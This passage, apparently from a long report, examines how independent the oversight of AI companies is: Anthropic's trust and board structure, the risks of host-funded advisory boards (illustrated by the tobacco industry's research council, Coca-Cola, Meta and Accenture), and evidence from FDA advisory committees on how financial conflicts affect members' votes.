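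Outsiders could not check the override, because Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs the trust. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no override in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement. The certificate also refers to a voting agreement, which was also unpublished in early October 2026 and might restrict whom the trust can put on the board. Without seeing these agreements, outsiders cannot tell whether the trust is fully independent.

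Anthropic answered the objection about the failsafe in advance. It called the trust an experiment that it was "not yet ready to hold" up as an example to others, and argued that people rarely get such a design right on the first try. This is a fair argument for having an override, since without one nobody could amend the trust if the trustees turned out to be incompetent or began to pursue their own aims. But it is not a reason to keep the override's threshold secret.

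#### What the public offering changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. The trust still elects four of the seven directors, but the way the other three are elected has changed. Previously, common shareholders elected two of them and investors with preferred shares elected one, according to loops. Now shareholders elect all three in a general vote, and a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of that vote. If most of the founders can't agree, their votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders' share lapses once their company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

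On paper, the founders control three seats and the trust controls four. But when the trust fills one particular seat of its four, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports. So the trust can be sure of filling only three seats, as many as the founders, and in a serious dispute the employees could decide who has the majority.

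The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) may have partly meant this when he concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. There is a case for letting employees decide, since they know the company well and the co-founders can't vote in the employee class. But they work for managers whom the founders lead, and many will own stock.

The trust can also fail to use its power. In October, loops noted that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May 2026, which left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the rules at that time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trustees could have ended the even split at any point by choosing a director.

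#### The trustees and their ties

On 21 October 2026 Anthropic announced that Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, had joined the trust. Stubbs helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. Until that month he was also the senior adviser on AI to Harvard's largest faculty, where he helped staff and students get access to several AI models, including Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). In that role he represented a customer and was not paid by Anthropic. Customers can be demanding, but his work there suggests that he already thought well of Claude.

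The other vacancy arose when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's Supreme Court, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He had been a trustee since January. Nothing suggests that he went easy on the company while a trustee. But the prospect of a senior job gives trustees a reason to please the company, much as the prospect of renewal does for advisers, and the company controls such jobs even though it has no control over trustees' seats. Anthropic (2026) stresses that trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors, which was presumably true of Cuéllar until he changed jobs. A rule barring trustees from working for the company for a few years after they leave would address this incentive more directly.

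Mowshowitz has a different complaint, that the trust looks like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety one. The four trustees after Stubbs's appointment were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Unlike Christiano, none of them is known mainly for work on AI safety. Anthropic believes AI will affect economies, security and science, so the trust needs people who understand those fields. Both views can be right, but to judge whether directors took a technical danger seriously, the trust will need either a member who can recognise one or its own advisers.

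The larger doubt is whether formal power over directors would survive a confrontation. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Four days later Altman was on his way back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him but lacked enough support among the people the company depended on. Anthropic's trustees would be one step further from management, and they would need the backing of the directors they had elected, and perhaps of the employees.

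## Who pays for the advice

Even a board that its host can't dismiss or dissolve needs money for members' fees, staff and any tests it commissions. The host usually provides that money and can use the budget to weaken the board or steer its advice, even if no member owns shares in the host or consults for it.

### How funding can affect advice

If an AI company gives its advisory board $3 million a year, the board can employ a few researchers and commission some tests. With $100,000, it could pay for little more than travel and meetings, and would have to rely on what the company's staff chose to tell it. A small budget can therefore make the advice worse even if the company puts no pressure on the members.

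The company also decides whether to pay again next year. Hoping for renewal affects a whole board much as hoping for reappointment affects one member, and the board's employees could also lose their jobs if the funding ends.

A company can also steer a board less obviously, by paying only for certain work. It might fund studies of risks that could arise in ten years but no tests of the model it will release next month. Each study could be honest and useful, but the board would have nothing to say about that release.

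Some advisers also hope to sell the company something else. If the firm that runs the board's tests has a consulting business, a large consulting contract with the company may matter more to it than the fee for the tests.

Fixing one of these problems may do nothing about the others. Paying five years in advance removes the threat of non-renewal for most of that time, but it doesn't help if the company has restricted the money to harmless subjects.

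### The tobacco industry's scientific advisers

The US tobacco industry steered its advisers' work for more than forty years. Lawsuits later forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents, so outsiders know far more about the industry's research council than about most company-funded boards.

Researchers had good evidence by 1950 that smoking caused lung cancer. The historian Allan Brandt described the main studies in *Written Direct*, his testimony for the government in a later lawsuit. In the United States, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham collected the smoking histories of 684 lung cancer patients and found that very few were non-smokers. Graham, a heavy smoker, had doubted the link when he began. In Britain, Richard Doll and Bradford Hill studied almost 650 patients and concluded that cigarettes caused the disease.

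The heads of the cigarette companies met in New York in December 1953 and agreed on a response with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The next month they ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to pay for research into smoking and health. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to fund it, and renamed the committee the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. The historian Karen Miller, whom *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes* quotes, concluded that the committee was "in essence" Hill & Knowlton.

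The Tobacco Industry Research Committee's Scientific Advisory Board looked impressive. Its first chairman, Clarence Cook Little, was a geneticist and cancer researcher who had been president of the University of Michigan. He and the other outside scientists reviewed applications from researchers at universities and hospitals and decided which to fund. Over the years, the grants came to hundreds of millions of dollars.

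The tobacco companies influenced the board's funding decisions before it read its first application by picking its original members, none of whom was known to believe that cigarettes caused disease. Little, who thought heredity was a more promising explanation for cancer, testified in 1960 that the committee had funded no studies of tobacco smoke. Much of the money went to general research on how cancer and heart disease develop. In a 1989 survey, only about one in six of the council's grantees said their research had anything to do with smoking and health.

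#### Projects that the board never reviewed

The council also paid for "special projects", which the industry's lawyers chose and the advisory board did not review. The lawyers wanted scientists who could testify in court or before Congress, and results that would help the companies there. The US Department of Justice (2003) alleged that six cigarette makers had approved projects on the lawyers' recommendation. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), which used internal documents from Brown & Williamson and its parent company, concluded that scientific merit had played little part in how lawyers selected outside research.

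Readers who saw that the council had paid for a study could easily assume that its eminent advisers had approved it. The industry understood this advantage, and notes from a 1978 meeting of company representatives described the council as a "front" for the special projects.

In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had broken federal racketeering law by deceiving the public for decades about smoking. She found that the research council was part of the deception. She wrote that the lawyers "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake", in a passage quoted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2010, according to the US Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

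This evidence is unusually strong because Kessler saw the companies' own records and heard witnesses from both sides. The case shows how far a group of companies can misuse an advisory board, but it is little help in estimating how often companies do so.

#### What the advisers believed

The tobacco industry's advisory board never publicly contradicted the industry's claim that nobody had proved smoking caused disease. Warner (1991, *Tobacco industry scientific advisors*) asked each of the board's 13 members whether they thought smoking caused lung cancer. Only four answered, despite repeated requests, and all four said it did. Two others had already said so in their scientific publications, so at least six of the 13 disagreed with their funders on the most important question. The other seven may have agreed with the funders, or may not have wanted to answer the survey.

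The companies asked these scientists which research proposals deserved money. Honest answers were enough to let the industry claim that distinguished experts were still investigating whether smoking was harmful. The experts' standing and the real grants made that claim more convincing. An honest board can therefore help to mislead the public if its host asks it only about side issues. The members could have prevented this by speaking out, and Warner notes that members of a similar body in Australia did speak out.

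Gordon Sato, a cell biologist and one of the American members, defended taking the money with a joke about Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century doctor who campaigned for hand-washing. A dean scolds Semmelweis for accepting money from a condom manufacturer, and Semmelweis replies that he has a machine in his basement that makes dirty money clean. According to *When researchers accept funding from the tobacco industry*, Sato meant that the use of research money matters more than its source.

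Sato was right that tobacco money could pay for good biology. But the companies benefited from giving the money, whatever the biologists discovered. They also gave widely. Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* reports a 1992 survey in which 52 of the 95 medical schools that replied had received tobacco funds. Between 1975 and 1988, Rockefeller University received $7.2 million in unrestricted funds from the company that became RJR Nabisco. A university that hopes for another gift like this may be slower to criticise the donor, even though the gift doesn't steer research directly.

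### Coca-Cola's Global Energy Balance Network

Industries have learned from each other how to fund science. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts that the sugar industry set up a research foundation in 1943 and that the tobacco committee hired its first scientific director in 1954. Sixty years later, Coca-Cola gave $1.5 million to start the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of scientists who argued that the public focused too much on diet and too little on exercise to control weight.

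The network's leaders were university researchers, and some had studied exercise for decades. Coca-Cola had also given close to $4 million since 2008 for projects by two of its founders. The network's website didn't disclose the company's support until Yoni Freedhoff, a Canadian obesity doctor, asked who was paying. The New York Times reported the funding in August 2015 and found that Coca-Cola had registered the website.

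The network's leaders said that Coca-Cola had no say in its work, but emails that the Associated Press published that November showed that the company had helped choose the leaders, edited the mission statement and suggested material for the website. The University of Colorado, where the network's president worked, had already returned a $1 million gift from the company. The network closed about a week after the emails came out, citing a lack of resources.

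By paying researchers who already emphasised exercise, Coca-Cola could make their side of a real scientific debate more prominent. It probably had no need to change what any of the scientists believed, and the emails don't show that it did. If the $1.5 million had been disclosed from the start, the public would have known who benefited from the message, but not that the company had helped to write the mission statement.

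### The trust behind Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has gone further than most companies to put a board's funding beyond its own control. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, committed $130 million to a new Delaware trust to fund the board, and expected the money to last about six years. It announced another $150 million in 2022, and it can't take back money it has already paid into the trust.

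The trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board owns a separate company, which employs the board's staff and pays its members. Trustees approve the budget and have a legal duty to serve the trust's purpose rather than Meta's interests, so Meta can't cut a member's pay after a ruling it dislikes or stop the staff's wages in the middle of a case. Schuett and colleagues suggest a similar structure for AI companies, in which a nonprofit or a public-benefit corporation (a business legally required to pursue a social aim as well as profit) would supply the board under contract.

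The arrangement has two weaknesses. Meta appointed the first trustees, who oversee the money it gave, and it decides how large the next instalment will be. If the board spent $40 million a year, Meta's two contributions, which total $280 million, would last seven years. Members could criticise Meta freely in the first year, but by the seventh they would have as much reason to please it as members of a board funded annually.

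Trustees may feel financial pressure before the current instalment runs out, because a board that expects less money has to start saving early. In 2024 the Oversight Board planned to lay off some of its staff, even though Meta could not withdraw money it had already given.

The cost is not much of an obstacle for the largest companies. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so the whole $280 million was roughly half a day's revenue. A start-up couldn't prepay that much, but it would also need a much smaller board.

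### Anthropic and Accenture

Embedded evaluators can cost far more than a board that meets a few times a year. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing whether they behave as their developers intend, and testing their safeguards (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for such work.

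Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that when the company announced this, it also said the money should come from pooled or government sources, which did not yet exist. The disclosure makes the problem public but doesn't reduce Accenture's incentive to keep its client happy.

Accenture's size gives its independence some protection. If Anthropic paid it the full $1 billion evenly over five years, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion a year. A small charity that received the same sum might not survive losing it.

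The larger concern is the rest of Accenture's business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to sell Claude to Accenture's clients and install it for them. Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An evaluation that found Claude unsafe could make it harder for Accenture to sell services built on Claude, even if Anthropic never complained about the finding.

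Accounting firms have faced this problem for decades. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts, and in 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Studies of whether such sales make audits worse have had mixed results. The Enron case is therefore a reason to worry that Accenture's other business will distort the evaluation, but not proof that it will.

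One argument for the partnership is that Accenture knows how large organisations use Claude and might find dangers that a laboratory test would miss. Accenture also has its own clients to protect from a faulty product. This would be more reassuring if somebody other than Anthropic could renew or end the contract.

### METR's refusal of payment

An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by refusing the company's money. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, accepts no compensation for its model evaluations or its reviews of companies' risk assessments. Donors pay for its work, so a company that dislikes a METR report has no fee to withhold.

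A company that doesn't pay its advisers can still withhold other support. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR access to models and free tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for a model's use. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so the tokens subsidise some of its other work. If a company stopped providing them, METR would have to pay for them or do less.

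Access to models may be harder to replace than tokens. METR's website lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models, 12 of which it produced in partnership with the developers. The other three cover Chinese models that anyone can download, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. METR also sometimes tests other companies' models after release without the companies' involvement. But before release, when a warning would be most useful, it can't test a model unless the developer gives it access.

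*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) raises a broader objection about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that wants AI companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Many of these organisations employ former AI company staff, or take money from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has paid for much of the research on AI's dangers. Some of those charities' donors have also invested in AI companies. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust a group called "Cleaner Futures" to inspect oil companies if it had similar ties to BP and Shell.

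Even an evaluator that refuses payment from the developer might soften a report because a former colleague wrote the safety plan, or because it hopes for a grant from someone who owns shares in the developer. Bak-Coleman documents these relationships but does not show that they changed any report. Many of the charities give money because they think AI is dangerous, so their influence could make evaluators more alarmed, which is the opposite of the bias people usually fear from industry funding.

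Qualified people are so scarce that banning everyone who has worked with an AI company would be impractical. Funding from several unrelated sources would help more, because an evaluator could then lose any one of them and keep operating.

### Keeping the host at a distance from the money

There are four main ways to pay for a board without giving its host control over each year's budget. The table compares them for a board that costs $10 million a year. It assumes that an endowment, a fund that spends only its investment returns, can pay out 4% of its value a year.

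| Funding model | Money needed at the start | Who can cut the funding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on all companies in an industry | $10 million | The legislature or regulator that sets the levy | Companies can lobby for better terms |
| Pooled fund | $10 million, shared among contributors | The contributors | They may all want the same answer |
| Endowment | $250 million | Nobody, once the donor has paid | High cost, and trustees who are hard to correct |
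| Prepaid five-year budget | $50 million | The host, at renewal | Pressure returns near the end |

A levy makes every company pay, including those that would rather not have an evaluator. In 2002 Congress created a levy, paid mostly by publicly traded companies, to fund a new regulator of auditors. No company can reduce its fee by threatening to choose a friendlier evaluator, but the industry as a whole can still bargain. Every five years, Congress considers renewing the fees that drug companies pay the FDA, after the agency has negotiated the terms with the industry.

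Pooled funds protect a board from any single contributor, but not from an interest that all the contributors share. Competing cigarette companies jointly funded the tobacco council, and they all wanted the public to doubt that smoking was harmful. AI companies also compete with each other, but they might all prefer a board that never recommends delaying releases.

Pooled funding works better when the funders want different answers. The Health Effects Institute, an American research body founded in 1980, usually gets about half of its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from vehicle makers. In the late 1990s it oversaw a new analysis of two studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. Industry groups had attacked the studies because the government was using them to justify stricter limits on pollution. The new analysis, published in 2000, largely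 confirmed the original results. One example can't show that the shared funding made the difference, but the institute reached a conclusion that its industry funders had reason to dislike.

Government funding has its own risks, because officials may also want a particular answer. A health secretary who can replace a vaccine committee could probably cut its budget too. An evaluator that gets money from both government and industry would be harder for either to control.

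An endowment gives a board the strongest protection from its host, since the board never has to ask for more money. It is also the least flexible form of funding. The donor has to provide 25 years' worth of spending at the start, and nobody can pressure a lazy or incompetent board by cutting its income.

Prepaid budgets are a cheaper compromise, provided that the host pays in advance. In 2017 the tobacco company Philip Morris International promised a new anti-smoking foundation about $80 million a year for twelve years. The company still held most of the money, so it was able to reduce the annual amount later.

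Rolling payments would fix much of what is wrong with a prepaid budget. An AI company could pay $50 million at the start and then $10 million at the end of each year, instead of $50 million every five years. The board would begin every year with five years of funding. If the company stopped paying after a critical report, the board could keep working for several years and tell the public what had happened.

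## Do financial ties change how advisers vote?

A board that already holds five years of funding can still have members who own shares in the host or consult for it. Such ties are conflicts of interest because they could give a member a reason to favour one answer. Most research on whether they affect advice concerns the FDA's committees, whose transcripts show how members voted and which financial interests they declared. Researchers can therefore check whether members with ties to the sponsor, the company whose product is under review, support its products more often than their colleagues do.

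Members with ties only to the sponsor seem somewhat more likely to support it. But ties the FDA allows have rarely decided a vote, and no study has fully separated the effect of money from the reasons companies hire particular experts.

### Recounting votes without the conflicted members

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) reviewed the transcripts of all 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. At least one voter declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings. Overall, 28% of voters had a conflict, counting each person once per meeting. Only about 1% of members were recused.

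Only 76 of the meetings included a suitable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. When the researchers recounted these votes without the members who had conflicts of interest, the margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but the majority position never changed.

Much of the 31 to 8 split may reflect how the margin is calculated rather than bias. If 12 members unanimously support a drug and two of them have conflicts, excluding those two cuts the margin from 12 votes to 10, even though they voted like everyone else. About half of the votes were unanimous.

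A better test compares members who sat in the same meeting and disagreed. In that comparison, members with ties to a competitor of the sponsor were 20% more likely than unconflicted colleagues to vote for the drug. Members with ties to the sponsor itself were 26% less likely, but that estimate comes from only 11 meetings, and its margin of error runs from 61% less likely to 39% more likely. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about how ties to the sponsor, which worry people most, affect votes.

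A meeting in February 2005, just after the study period, shows that conflicted members can decide a result. A committee was considering whether three painkillers, all COX-2 inhibitors, were too dangerous to stay on the market. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favor of the drugs, compared with 56% among the other members. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs. Journalists picked this meeting because it was striking, so it can't show how often conflicted members decide a result.

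The FDA disputed how Lurie and colleagues had interpreted their results, and hired a consultancy, Eastern Research Group, to repeat the analysis with more data. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) added later meetings and two more FDA centres, which handle medical devices and biological products such as vaccines. It covered 172 votes up to March 2008, and at least one member had a conflict at 139 of those meetings.

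Leaving out the conflicted members would have changed seven of the 139 results. Six of the changes would only have made or broken a tie. The seventh would have reversed a 9 to 6 vote in 2007 that the benefits of FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, exceeded its risks for children aged one to four with no history of wheezing.

The larger sample also confirmed the problem with unanimous votes. Across all meetings, removing members with ties to the sponsor made the margin less favourable to the product 49 times and more favourable 19 times. When Ackerley and colleagues excluded the unanimous votes, the counts were 19 and 18.

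Members with ties to competitors again favoured the product, casting 95 votes for it when about 83 would be expected from how their unconflicted colleagues voted. The FDA had argued that such members were voting against their own financial interests, which suggested that money did not bias their votes. The figures are consistent with that argument, but also with Lurie and colleagues' earlier explanation that people who work with any drug company may think well of the industry in general.

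Ackerley and colleagues treated every tie alike, so a small consulting fee counted as much as a large shareholding. If only a few kinds of tie affect votes, averaging them with many harmless ones would hide the effect.

### Ties to the sponsor alone

Pham-Kanter (2014) had enough data to separate kinds of tie, with 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions at 379 drug committee meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only ties were to the sponsor were more likely to vote in its favour than members with no ties (odds ratio 1.49). For members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors, the odds ratio was 1.16, which was not statistically significant. It was 4.97 for members who had served on an advisory board for the sponsor but not for its competitors.

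The odds of a yes vote are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. If members without ties have a 50% chance of voting yes, their odds are 1 to 1. An odds ratio of 1.49 then gives members with ties odds of 1.49 to 1, which is a chance of 1.49 in 2.49, or about 60%. If members without ties have an 80% chance, the same ratio gives members with ties a chance of only 86%. With an odds ratio of 4.97, a 50% chance for members without ties would mean an 83% chance for members with ties.

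Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, the publisher's summary of the study, gives results for other ties. Members who owned part of the sponsor, or were paid to speak for it, were also more likely to support its products if they had no ties to competitors. Members who took speaking or similar fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties.

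These findings are only weak evidence that advisers with several clients are safer than advisers with one. The study's significance levels imply a plausible range of about 1.04 to 2.1 for ties to the sponsor alone and about 0.8 to 1.75 for ties to both sides. These ranges overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. The range for service on the sponsor's advisory board is about 1.6 to 15, so the link is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

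Golec and Cooper (2015), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, also object that Pham-Kanter counted every question members voted on. Some meetings had as many as 17, so a few meetings with many questions could have driven the result.

The study also does not show that the money changed anyone's mind, since companies may pay experts who already believed in their products. Readers of the committee's advice have reason to discount the paid experts' votes in either case, but banning payments would remove the bias only if the payments caused it.

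### How often would this change a panel's decision?

A member's bias matters less if the panel would have reached the same decision without it. The table shows how often the extra yes votes from members with ties would turn a rejection into an approval. It assumes an 11-member panel whose members vote independently, and that members without ties have a 50% chance of voting yes.

| Members with the tie | Any tie to the sponsor alone (odds ratio 1.49) | Service on the sponsor's advisory board (odds ratio 4.97) |
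|---|---|---|
| One | 2.4% of meetings | 8.2% of meetings |
| Two | 4.8% | 16.4% |
| Four | 9.6% | 31.1% |

These figures apply to products on which experts are evenly divided. If each unconflicted member had an 80% chance of voting yes, even four members with the weaker bias would change the result at only about 0.5% of meetings. FDA panels are often far from evenly divided. Of the 172 votes that Ackerley and colleagues studied, 79 were unanimous, which would almost never happen if each member were equally likely to vote yes or no.

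The calculation also leaves out what members say to each other. Canen and Iaryczower found that deliberation makes FDA panels more accurate, so colleagues may change a biased member's mind. But a respected expert with a conflict of interest could also persuade the rest of the panel, and recounting the votes without that expert would then miss most of the conflict's effect on the outcome.

A modest bias in a few members would seldom change a majority, even if it were real, which helps explain why Pham-Kanter found a bias while the earlier studies found few changed results. At a typical meeting in her data, about 13% of the members had a reported conflict, or one or two people on a panel of 11. In Ackerley and colleagues' data, ties to competitors outnumbered ties to sponsors by more than three to one.

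### Studies that found no bias, or the opposite

The FDA uses the term "appearance issues" for ties that fall short of a legal conflict but could still make people doubt a member's impartiality, such as a close relationship with someone at the company or a financial tie that ended more than a year ago. Lurie studied these issues with Xu and other colleagues while working at the agency, and their 2017 paper covers meetings from 2008 to 2014. Lurie (2024), in *Testimony of Peter Lurie, MD, MPH*, calls the result reassuring because the researchers found no association with votes, but says the study had limited statistical power. GAO cites a count of 201 permissions for members with appearance issues across 385 meetings in the same years, or about one for every two meetings. A modest bias would be hard to detect with so few cases.

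Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that the relationship between financial ties and votes depends on how a conflict is defined. Members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition, but significantly less likely to under a broader one. Members' characteristics, such as their expertise, predicted votes better than financial ties did. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, an earlier version of the paper, also found that links to advocacy groups mattered more than financial ties.

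In their 2015 report, Golec and Cooper tried to judge whether votes were right by comparing them with the FDA's final decision. They found that when the agency approved a drug, conflicted members were about 40% less likely than others to have opposed it, and took this as a sign that conflicted members judge drugs better. However, the FDA heard the members' advice before it decided, and the agency and the conflicted members would also agree if both leaned towards industry. The Searle Civil Justice Institute, which published the report, had a lawyer from the drug company Pfizer on its board of overseers. This is the kind of tie the report studied, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

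The safety record of drugs after approval is a better benchmark, because a drug's side effects don't depend on what the committee said. Golec and Cooper summarise Susan Moffitt's study of new drugs from 1986 to 2009. Drugs that a committee had reviewed were less likely to have safety problems later, but problems were more common when the committee had included members with conflicts. That could mean that conflicts make committees too lenient, or that conflicts are most common in fields with riskier drugs.

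#### Pooling the evidence

*Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) combined studies of these three kinds of document and of reviews of medical research. Documents whose authors had financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to recommend the drug or device (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). For advisory committee reports alone, the ratio was 1.20 (0.99 to 1.45), just short of statistical significance. A ratio of 1.20 would raise a 50% chance of a favourable report to 60%, the same size of shift as Pham-Kanter found for individual votes. Nejstgaard and colleagues warn that other differences between the documents could explain the link.

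*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a more recent review by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, covers 18 studies published up to 2022. It found mixed evidence on members' votes, but members of the public who spoke at the meetings were consistently more likely to support the product if they had financial ties, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1.

#### Why the results differ

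Screening probably explains much of the contrast between voters and public speakers. The FDA doesn't exclude speakers because of their ties, and sponsors pay some of them to travel to the meeting. The agency's ethics staff do screen voting members and are likely to exclude those with the most serious conflicts, so studies of votes cover only the ties that the staff allowed. Lurie compares this to "evaluating the effectiveness of a sieve by the items that slipped through". A weak link between ties and votes among screened members may therefore mean that the screening works, and doesn't show that larger ties would be harmless.

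Many of the ties that remain may also be too small to matter. *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?* (Golec and Vernon, 2009) found that committee meetings had little or no effect on the share prices of the companies involved. If a member owns $20,000 of shares in a large drug company and the vote moves the price by 1%, the member gains or loses $200. A consulting contract that the company might not renew could matter more.

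The effect of expertise is harder to separate from the effect of money. Drug companies want to hire leading specialists, so members with ties may know more about the disease than their colleagues. Their knowledge could make them more critical of a poor drug or quicker to see the value of a good one. Depending on the drugs in the sample, this could hide a financial bias or create the appearance of one. Researchers can't randomly assign consulting contracts to FDA advisers, so they can only adjust for differences they can measure.

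The figures also rely on what members declare. They leave out payments members receive after the vote, and most omit indirect ties, such as the links to drug-funded advocacy groups that Kanter and Mankowitz found among patient and consumer representatives.

### What excluding people costs

If the best-informed people also have the most ties, a host that excludes everyone with a conflict may get advice that is more impartial but less informed. The FDA can avoid this by granting a waiver, which lets an adviser take part despite a conflict. In 2007 Congress limited the number of waivers, and the agency lowered the largest financial interest it would consider waiving from $100,000 to $50,000.

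Conflicts then became rare. According to Golec and Cooper, at least one voter had a conflict at 70% to 90% of drug meetings in the years before 2008. The share fell to 29% in 2008 and 3% in 2010. Congress lifted the cap on waivers in 2012, but they didn't become common again. GAO reports that fewer than 4% of participants received waivers in each year from 2015 to 2024.

Cooper and Golec found that the restrictions on members with industry ties sharply reduced members' average expertise. Votes for approval became more common, although people had expected the restrictions to make committees stricter. One possible explanation is that less expert members find it harder to spot flaws in a company's evidence.

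The drop in expertise is the best evidence that excluding advisers with financial ties has a downside, but the effect on votes is less certain. Because the new limits applied to all the committees at once, there was no unaffected group for comparison. The mix of drugs may have changed, and the FDA changed its voting procedure at about the same time. An increase in votes for approval also doesn't necessarily mean that the committees gave worse advice.

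Some evidence from before the 2007 law also suggests that experts without conflicts of interest were hard to find. Eastern Research Group conducted a study for the FDA of a sample of meetings from 2005 and 2006. According to Golec and Cooper's summary, members with more expertise were more likely to need waivers, and many comparable replacements would also have needed waivers or might not have been available.

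In 2005, an FDA advisory committee reviewed muraglitazar, a diabetes drug. It had to consider whether the drug harmed the heart, but no cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict of interest. The committee backed the drug. Within weeks, outside cardiologists published an analysis of the trial data that linked it to more deaths, heart attacks and strokes, and its makers abandoned it the following year. A cardiologist on the committee might have warned of these risks, although the FDA could have invited one without a conflict.

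Lurie and colleagues thought that the shortage of unconflicted experts was partly due to too little effort to find them. In their data, conflict rates ranged from 10% on the reproductive health committee to 51% on the anaesthetics committee, and were 20% or less on seven of the 16 committees. GAO told the FDA in 2008 that it could find more qualified people without conflicts by improving its recruitment. But these differences between committees may also reflect how much money companies spend in each field. The cancer-drug committee received 24 waivers between 2018 and 2024, the most of any drug committee, while nine others received none.

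A host can let a conflicted expert join the discussion but not vote, as the FDA can do by granting a limited waiver. If this had happened with the cardiologist in 2005, the committee would have heard a specialist's view of the heart data without counting a conflicted vote. The expert could still sway the other members, but they would know about the conflict and could ask questions.

### What this means for AI advisers

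FDA committee members who had served on the sponsor's own advisory board were the most inclined to vote in the sponsor's favour. This finding is the closest to an AI company's situation, because everyone on its advisory board has that tie by definition. Being paid and consulted may create the inclination, in which case even a carefully chosen board will acquire it over time. Or companies may invite people who already like their products, in which case an AI company could reduce the inclination by letting someone else choose the members. We can't tell from the FDA data which explanation is right, and both could be true.

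Equity is a larger worry in AI than in the FDA studies. The one waiver GAO found at 17 meetings of the FDA's opioid committees went to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. If the committee's advice had moved those prices by 2%, the member would have gained or lost at most $1,000. A researcher who left an AI company with $5 million of its shares would lose $100,000 if a delayed release cut the price by 2%. No FDA study shows how people vote with that much at stake, because the agency would not let them vote. A bias that shows up with small stakes is unlikely to disappear with large ones, so the case for keeping shareholders from voting on their own company's products is strong even without direct evidence.

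The studies offer much less evidence about past employment. Ackerley and colleagues recorded 950 declared interests, and only six were jobs held by the member or the member's spouse. The nearest comparison is the research on appearance issues, which can include ties that ended more than a year earlier. It found no bias, but could easily have missed a modest one. Former employees may also lean either way, since some leave an AI company because they think it is reckless, while others keep close friends there.

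Qualified people are so scarce that an AI company can't easily bar all its former employees and collaborators from its advisory board, and nobody has measured the bias that a ban would prevent. The company would do better to limit them to a minority of the votes. Under the table's assumptions, one member with the weaker bias would change about one close decision in 40, and four such members would change about one in ten.

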